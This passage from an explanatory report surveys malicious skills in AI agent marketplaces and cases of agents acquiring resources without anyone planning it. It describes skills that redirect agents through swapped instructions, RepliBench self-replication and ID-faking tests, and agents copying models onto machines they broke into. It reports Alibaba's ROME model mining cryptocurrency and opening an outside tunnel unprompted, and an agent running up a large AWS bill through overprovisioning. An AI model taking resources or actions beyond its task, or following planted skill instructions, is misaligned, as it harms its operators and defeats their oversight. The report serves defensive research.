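| Koi, 16 February | Skills found as ClawHub grew | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 8%) |
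| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | Latest versions of skills, judged automatically | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) |

ClawHub had removed many of the early skills by the time the figure fell to 0.3 percent, so the fall doesn't show that attackers lost interest. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, also say their data shouldn't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are.

The counts depend as much on the definition of "malicious" as on the date. Besides the 206 malicious skills, ClawHub's review labelled 25,504 as suspicious, or 38 percent of the total. Snyk's headline refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, but its article gives 1,467 as the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless ones such as a password left in the text.

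### What ClawHub changed and what still got through

Removing skills by hand didn't keep attackers out for long. On 3 February, ClawHub took down a skill that imitated its own command-line tool and had been downloaded 7,743 times. Researchers found a renamed copy on the marketplace later that day, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.

OpenClaw's founder then let users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users reported. This probably helped, although an attacker with three accounts could use the rule to hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

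Later that month, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks code with many antivirus engines and a language model. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones and rescans all skills daily. OpenClaw said this would not catch everything, because harmful instructions written in plain English have no virus signature.

Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scanning hadn't blocked:

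- Two posed as trading assistants for Mac users. They repeated the ClawHavoc trick with a new server and different malware.
- One put its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the skill.
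- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from the finding. The last two are probably the hardest for a virus scanner to catch, because the agent only has to follow the skill's instructions for the publisher to make money.

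Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills in April and found one that had passed ClawHub's checks even though it could download and run any code its publisher chose. The publisher's server was offline, so Tencent simulated it to show the attack. The skill may have been another researcher's test, because its script was named poc.py and "poc" is a common abbreviation for "proof of concept".

In June, OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that checks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's description and its behavior. Its findings alone don't block a skill. A language model evaluates them along with results from VirusTotal and a third scanner, which checks code for dangerous patterns, and then gives a verdict.

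The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 82 percent of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. OpenClaw plausibly attributes the disagreement to the scanners looking for different kinds of risk. However, the model that gives the verdict receives the scanners' results as input, so its agreement with VirusTotal doesn't show that VirusTotal is right.

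*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on more than 1,100 skills with known labels. The best scanner adopted by a marketplace missed 4.9 percent of malicious skills and flagged 17.8 percent of harmless ones. If 0.3 percent of a marketplace's skills are malicious, as in the May data, that scanner would flag about 60 harmless skills for every malicious one it caught. A scanner that no marketplace had adopted missed 7 percent of malicious skills but flagged only 6.3 percent of harmless ones.

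Yang and colleagues also collected ClawHub's public scan reports and found that, by SkillSpector's own rules, 46 percent of skills should not be installed. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

Some of the misses look fixable. In several cases the scanner detected the malicious behaviour but rated it as minor, or a later review step dismissed the finding. Yang and colleagues rewrote one scanner's instructions to address such errors, and its accuracy improved in eight of nine settings.

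### Entries that changed after people trusted them

A scan before publication can't catch an entry that becomes malicious in a later update. In September 2025, Koi Security reported an early example, an npm package called postmark-mcp. It was an unofficial MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Koi estimated from download figures that hundreds of organizations were using the package, but it didn't identify any.

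A skill's behavior can also change without a new version. In June 2026, a security company called AIR published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. After the skill passed its checks, AIR replaced the page. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review through public records on GitHub. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's own claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. Rescanning the skill's files daily wouldn't reveal this kind of change unless the scanner also followed the link.

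Criminals have used the same waiting tactic on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for installations to build up and then made the copies steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, which is the number of downloads rather than victims.

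Zenity (2026), the security company that found the campaign, says one malicious skill went undetected for several months and became one of the 150 most popular on its registry. Vercel and Microsoft have removed the skills, but according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

Scanners were still missing malicious skills in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR also found an attacker who had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. Each copy came with a genuine, signed program that loaded the attacker's code from the same folder. One copy was still on skills.sh and had passed three security audits.

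AIR found the malware in 487 public code repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of other repositories, so there were far fewer separate sources. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them using a stolen GitHub credential. These alterations are clearer evidence of harm than a download count, although they don't show that a malicious skill stole the credential.

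### Failures by the marketplace operator

A flaw in the marketplace itself can also expose users. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that the security company found in ClawHub in March 2026. ClawHub limited how often one person's downloads could count towards a skill's total, but anyone could call the function that raised the total. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and added thousands of fake downloads, which took the skill to the top of its category.

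Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. Each run sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort, and a real attacker could have taken much more. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. The runs are good evidence that popularity attracts users, but they don't show how many people were affected, since one installation can account for many runs.

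In October 2025, the security company GitGuardian reported a more serious flaw in Smithery, a registry that also hosts MCP servers for their publishers. A publisher could read files on Smithery's machine by submitting a server whose build settings pointed outside its own folder. One file held a credential that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers. An attacker could have used it to change honest publishers' servers and collect the keys that users sent to those servers. Smithery had fixed the flaw in June, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone had abused it.

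An agent can't avoid this kind of failure by choosing more carefully, because the entry, its publisher and its description can all be genuine while someone else controls the server.

### Whether an agent made the choice

The closest evidence about what agents select comes from *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which makes a browser for businesses. Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, and these appeared over 600 times in public registries, sometimes with the attacker's installation instructions copied in full.

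Island then asked three AI products for tools without giving them any links. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the malicious repository's instructions, which included clicking past a security warning. In other runs, Claude Code detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the malicious repository.

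These tests show that a malicious entry can get from an open search into an agent's advice, but Island doesn't report how many runs it made, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Island's requests also closely matched the names of the malicious repositories, "walmart-mcp" and "claude-skill-cinematic-prompt". In each example, a person would still have had to download and run the file.

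Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's skill because it had the highest score, which the fake downloads had raised. Silverfort describes only this one choice, made at its request, but Tencent presents it as proof that agents automatically install the most downloaded skills.

| Case | Who chose the entry | What the evidence shows |
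|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Probably people, in most cases | Working malware and many downloads |
| postmark-mcp | Developers, as far as is known | Code that copied private emails, with an estimated number of users |
| Smithery | Users who had picked honest servers | Exposure only |
| Silverfort's skill | Mostly people, it appears, and one agent in a test | Real runs that sent back names and domains |
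| skills.sh copies | Not established | Code that stole credentials, with installation totals |
| FakeGit | People, and three AI products in tests | Working malware and recommendations of it |

The ClawHavoc attackers wrote mainly for human readers, whereas the laboratory attacks on tool selection tried to make a model choose one tool over others with similar descriptions. The campaign therefore can't confirm the high success rates from the laboratory. It shows that attackers will post large numbers of malicious entries in an open marketplace within weeks of its launch, and an agent searching that marketplace would encounter the same entries. An agent that can install skills and run commands could also complete every step that the attackers asked people to take.

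### How far to trust the security companies

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. Koi, Snyk and Silverfort each recommend their own scanner or plugin, and Zenity announced its findings in the same press release as a new scanning service. The reports also aren't always independent of one another. Unit 42's report cites Koi's findings as background and promotes Koi's product, which Palo Alto Networks now sells.

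The companies also choose which cases to publish. They favor striking ones and usually don't report searches that find nothing, so the published cases can't be used to estimate what share of entries is malicious. Academic counts can also fall when someone rechecks them. Yang and colleagues checked 157 skills that an earlier study had listed as malicious and confirmed only 95. They judged the others harmless, risky without bad intent, or too ambiguous to classify.

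The evidence that particular skills were malicious is much stronger than the evidence for the number of installations or the amount of money stolen. Koi, Antiy and Unit 42 published the names of skills along with file fingerprints and server addresses that other researchers can check, and Koi and Antiy separately describe the same theft by rankaj. The installation and theft figures rarely come with comparable evidence.

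## Unplanned acquisition: arguments, capability tests and incidents

In tests from early 2025, before ARD or x402 existed, AI agents could already rent computing power from cloud providers. In two widely reported cases since then, agents used computing power in ways nobody had planned, through access people had already given them. A catalog with built-in payment could still make this kind of acquisition easier, mainly by removing sign-ups and identity checks, but neither the tests nor the cases show by how much.

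### From search to acquisition

Suppose an agent with a funded wallet is analysing a large dataset and runs short of computing power. Without a catalog, it has to know of a provider or find one on the web, then open an account, confirm an email address and add a card. With a catalog and x402, it describes what it needs, picks a provider from the results and pays for the request. This works even if nobody had heard of the provider beforehand and the provider doesn't know who is paying.

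Some developers want agents to acquire resources on their own. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based economy for agents, describes agents that rent processors, buy credits from model providers and hire other agents without human intervention. It presents dependence on human sponsors as a problem for its payment system to solve.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) extends the idea by describing what an agent would need to support itself. The agent would earn money to pay its own running costs and, once its savings passed a set amount, rent another machine and start a copy of itself there. For example, if it cost $10 a day to run, earned $12 a day and needed $60 to start a copy, it could afford one every 30 days. If it earned $9 a day, it would eventually run out of money. According to the paper, the agent would probably depend on sellers of computing power and language-model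 access that accept cryptocurrency, because it has no legal identity with which to open a bank account.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, treat such access as a danger in itself. Banks have to identify their customers (know-your-customer, or KYC, checks) and can freeze accounts, but someone with a cryptocurrency wallet can often avoid both. They argue that, because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, the ability to obtain it is almost the same as the ability to acquire resources in general. They add that money helps with nearly any goal, so an agent might seek it even when its goal is harmless. They name x402 as part of the infrastructure that makes cryptocurrency payments easier.

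### What still limits an agent

Payments can still be controlled when a seller skips the identity check. Marino and Juels note that exchanges and companies that hold customers' wallets can impose checks, and that the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze funds. x402 payments usually use a stablecoin and go through a facilitator, so they are easier to stop than a Bitcoin transfer. Marino and Juels argue that users can still get around these controls, for example through exchanges in countries with little regulation. An agent would have to do this deliberately, but a series of payments of a tenth of a cent might never attract enough attention to make it necessary.

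Identity checks could also happen earlier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, proposes that the person or company deploying an agent first complete an identity check, which would link a legal identity to the agent's digital one. The platform running the agent would then watch for money laundering. Investigators would know whom to contact after a harmful purchase, but an agent with an honest, identified owner could still buy something the owner never wanted.

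*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that companies keep a broader record, called "Know Your Agent", of who operates the agent, which services it may contact, how much it may transfer and how someone can revoke its permissions. The paper distinguishes what an agent can technically do from what it is permitted to do. Search mostly affects the first, since an agent can find many new services in a catalog without anyone deciding that it may use them.

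Budgets also still apply. An agent with $20 in a prepaid wallet can spend only $20, however many sellers it finds. The exception is an agent that earns more than it spends, as in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, but earning looks much harder than finding sellers, since the median paid seller in the x402 Bazaar had taken in less than $4. A budget doesn't limit the use of free services, and an agent can do harm with a free account or a free trial of a cloud machine.

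Most of what the catalogs list may matter little for unplanned acquisition. An agent that can choose from 10,000 weather forecasts has hardly more power than an agent with one. Sellers of computing power, login credentials, human labour or access to other agents matter far more, and one of them could matter more than all the forecasts together. The number of entries in a catalog is therefore a poor measure of how much it adds to what an agent can do.

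The most serious objection is still that a capable agent can find services and sign up for them with just a browser. A set of tests from 2025 measured some of the skills this would take.

### What RepliBench found in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025), a set of tests to measure whether an agent could copy itself across the internet without help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test four abilities separately: obtaining resources, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running.

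The resource tasks are the most relevant here. In one, the agent had to sign up for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it had to create a Bitcoin wallet and send a transaction. In a third, it had to get past a simple identity check by producing a fake ID card and a matching selfie. The researchers ran everything in a closed environment and simulated outside services where they could.

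According to AISI's *RepliBench*, a summary on the institute's website, models were already good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check. Some tried to draw an ID card from simple shapes in code, but the results were unconvincing. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without a person's help, but expected better image generators to improve their performance on the identity check.

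The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 of them when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are more generous than they look, because they give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts reaches 50 percent when the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is about 6.7 percent. Counting the best of ten is reasonable for opening an account, since an agent can often try again, but less reasonable for stealing weights, where a failed attempt might alert someone.

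RepliBench supports both sides of the argument about catalogs. It shows that models could find and rent computing power in early 2025 without anything like ARD. But they couldn't pass the identity check, and payment per request removes that check where sellers accept such payment. AISI also found that models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. A catalog entry gives an agent such an interface in place of an unfamiliar website, so catalogs may help weaker agents more than strong ones.

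### Later results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The top models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at running copies on new machines and keeping them going.

The rise doesn't show that models had learned to pass identity checks. AISI says the 11 groups cover weights, computing power, replication and persistence, and doesn't list obtaining money. The scores also come from models that are more than a year old, so today's best models would probably score considerably higher.

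AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified. In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete many steps in a row unnoticed, and a small chance of failure at each step adds up. For example, an agent with a 90 percent chance of success at each step would complete ten independent steps only about 35 percent of the time.

An agent might not need to buy computing power. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that agents could copy a model onto other machines by breaking into them, with a success rate of up to 81 percent. A catalog would have made little difference to those agents, because they took computing power instead of finding a seller.

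### Whether agents try

These tests measure what agents can do when asked. AISI says that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't mean that a model would try to copy itself unprompted, and it reported in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of models doing so. In the original tests, a few models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to continue, and others skipped parts of their tasks that seemed ethically dubious.

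An agent that never tries to obtain anything beyond its task is fairly safe even with a large catalog, but one that does try might need only a browser to succeed. A refusal in a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, especially if it refused because it noticed it was being tested.

### The ROME training run

The clearest report of an agent taking resources unprompted comes from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained a model called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. During these attempts, ROME could call tools and run code on the company's cloud machines.

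Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed it starting those actions. In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an external address, which would have let an outsider get past the firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither activity was mentioned in its instructions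 or required for its tasks.

The comparison with the training records makes an outside attacker unlikely, but the researchers don't report how much computing power the mining used, whether it earned any coins or who would have received them. They call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect, but publish no reasoning from the model that would explain the mining. The model may have been pursuing money as a means to some other end, or repeating steps from its training data that had nothing to do with its task.

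Other accounts go further than the paper. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened network tunnels in order to mine, but the researchers report the connection and the mining as separate observations. Axios' headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests that the agent escaped, but the researchers don't report that the model copied itself or left Alibaba's systems.

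The account mentions no catalog, and the agent wouldn't have needed one because Alibaba had already supplied the processors, the ability to run code and an outside connection. The case therefore doesn't show an agent finding and acquiring a new service, but it is good evidence that training can lead an agent to use resources in ways nobody requested. The team responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the model's later training. Blocking outside connections that the tasks didn't need would have been a useful second safeguard, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

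### The DN42 cloud bill

In May 2026, an agent ran up a large cloud bill while doing roughly what its user had asked. On 9 May, someone using the name JertLinc3522 posted a request to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the techniques that connect the large networks of the internet. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the poster said it was an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. The poster also said that the user had supplied an AWS key, which would expire the following week.

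Building such an index would involve checking which services answer on each machine. According to Lan Tian's post, members often do this, usually after announcing it and letting others opt out. The agent set up far more than the job needed. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent's operator had given it full access to AWS. The agent chose five powerful machines, each with 48 virtual processors, and added further services to share the load and cover failures. It then submitted the same setup file repeatedly, which duplicated everything.

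The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

The evidence for this case is weaker than the exact figures suggest. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that the details rest on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders can't easily check. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the first message, and the later email about the bill asked for donations. Lan Tian's post has sections on misleading the agent and wasting its outgoing AWS traffic, so DN42 members may have caused some of the cost. The bankruptcy claim in the title is probably a joke.

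If the account is accurate, this was unplanned acquisition with no sign of a hidden goal. The agent badly overestimated what its task required and had permission to buy it all. The operator reportedly concluded that the next attempt would need a better agent. A more capable model might have chosen a smaller machine, but a limit on machine size would have worked with any model.

No catalog appears in the account of the incident. The operator had already chosen the provider and supplied the key, and AWS is a well-known service. Payment through x402 might have reduced the loss, since a wallet prepaid with $50 would have capped spending at that amount. AWS bills customers after use, and InfoQ reports that AWS cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, so an automatic budget alert may arrive after the money is spent. A company can also limit such losses on AWS by setting alerts for new machines, which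 arrive within minutes, or by blocking expensive machine types.

### Testing what a catalog adds

Researchers could measure a catalog's effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a catalog, keeping its wallet and browser the same. They would count everything it obtained beyond what each task required. None of the tests described here makes this comparison. AISI does not mention a catalog in its descriptions of RepliBench, and the Agent Money Benchmark varied the model but not its access to sellers.

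If the catalog in such an experiment sold only forecasts and market data, the agent would have little of importance to acquire, and a finding of no difference would not apply to catalogs that sell computing power. The researchers should test both strong and weak models, since weak ones may gain more from a tidy list of services. They should also record the services each agent found separately from those it used, because a catalog that helped agents find twice as many sellers without changing what they bought would be much less worrying than one that led them to open new accounts.

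### What a $20 purchase can carry

Even a purchase that a user approved can give an agent more power than anyone intended. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated computer with permission only to read data. The agent orders the right product, pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, so every check of the payment and the order succeeds. But the provider delivers an administrator's credential that also lets the agent act on outside networks.

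The paper has several examples of the same problem:

| What the agent does | What the payment and order checks show | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one computer for $20 | Correct order, price and delivery | An administrator's credential |
| Signs up for free workers under four names | Nothing spent | Four workers, where the limit was one |
| Gets a refund on a credential, then buys another | Money back within budget | Two working credentials, where the limit was one |
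| Acquires two permissions that are each acceptable alone | Both allowed | The power to read sensitive data and publish it |

The free workers show most clearly that budgets are not enough, because a limit of zero dollars would not have stopped them. The refund shows that access can also remain after the payment is returned, because a refund doesn't cancel the credential unless somebody also switches it off.

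Zhu and Wang prove that no check limited to the transaction can solve this in general. Suppose two purchases produce identical records *T*, but one delivers a safe credential and the other a dangerous one. A checker that sees only *T* has to give the same answer *g*(*T*) both times, so it will either accept the dangerous credential or reject the safe one. The proof depends on the records being identical. If the provider added a reliable, signed statement of everything the credential could do, a checker could tell the two apart.

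Their solution adds a second decision after delivery. For the $20 computer, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system checks that the task allows it.
2. The system reserves the $20.
3. It sends the order to the provider.
4. When the credential arrives, the system keeps it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. The system asks the provider what the credential can actually do, instead of relying on the product description.
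6. It compares those powers with the task's limits, counting everything the agent already holds. Only if they fit does the agent get a way to use the computer.

The agent receives only a reference to the credential, and the system rechecks each protected use before carrying it out. An old approval no longer works once the user's rules change. Limits apply to everything under the same controller, so an agent can't get around a limit of one worker by using another name or splitting its orders.

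Cloud companies already have parts of this. AWS, for example, separates permission to start a machine from permission to give it a particular set of powers. Zhu and Wang want one set of rules to cover many providers and kinds of resource, including accounts and other agents.

### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 60 constructed cases, 12 for each of five kinds of resource. The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker gave the same results. Six simpler checkers, which checked only things such as the price or the order, accepted all 60 because the researchers had built every case to pass them. The test illustrates how simple checks can miss unsafe purchases, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real ones.

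A further test used real software containers (isolated environments for running programs) on a local machine. Both harmless attempts ran to completion. None of the 16 unsafe attempts, which included missing permits and settings changed after approval, led to an unauthorized start. No language model chose any of the actions, and the tests involved no real payments, online accounts or cloud providers. The results are good evidence that the software follows its rules in anticipated cases, but not of how an agent would behave while trying to get around it.

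Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median test case took about 2 milliseconds, not counting network delays or the time a provider needs to respond. Getting the necessary information is harder. The final decision requires 39 facts, and each was checked against 32 parts of public sources, including the specifications for AP2, UCP, A2A and MCP. Of the 1,248 combinations of fact and source, 1,230 were missing. Those protocols were designed for other purposes, so the gaps aren't faults in them, but somebody would have to obtain most of the facts from providers.

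The safety proofs also assume that every acquisition goes through the system and that providers' answers are authentic. An agent with unrestricted internet access could violate the first assumption by signing up with a provider directly. In the ROME case, the agent misused processors it already had, so a check on new acquisitions would have helped only if the system had also controlled what the agent ran on them. For DN42, a limit on the number of active machines could have blocked the duplicates.

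The design is hardest to combine with open discovery. The system accepts resources only from providers for which someone has written a profile explaining how to read their credentials and settings. An agent could still find an unfamiliar cloud company in a catalog, but it couldn't use anything it bought there until a person had written that profile. Buying a single weather forecast would normally fall outside these rules, because it creates no new account or credential.
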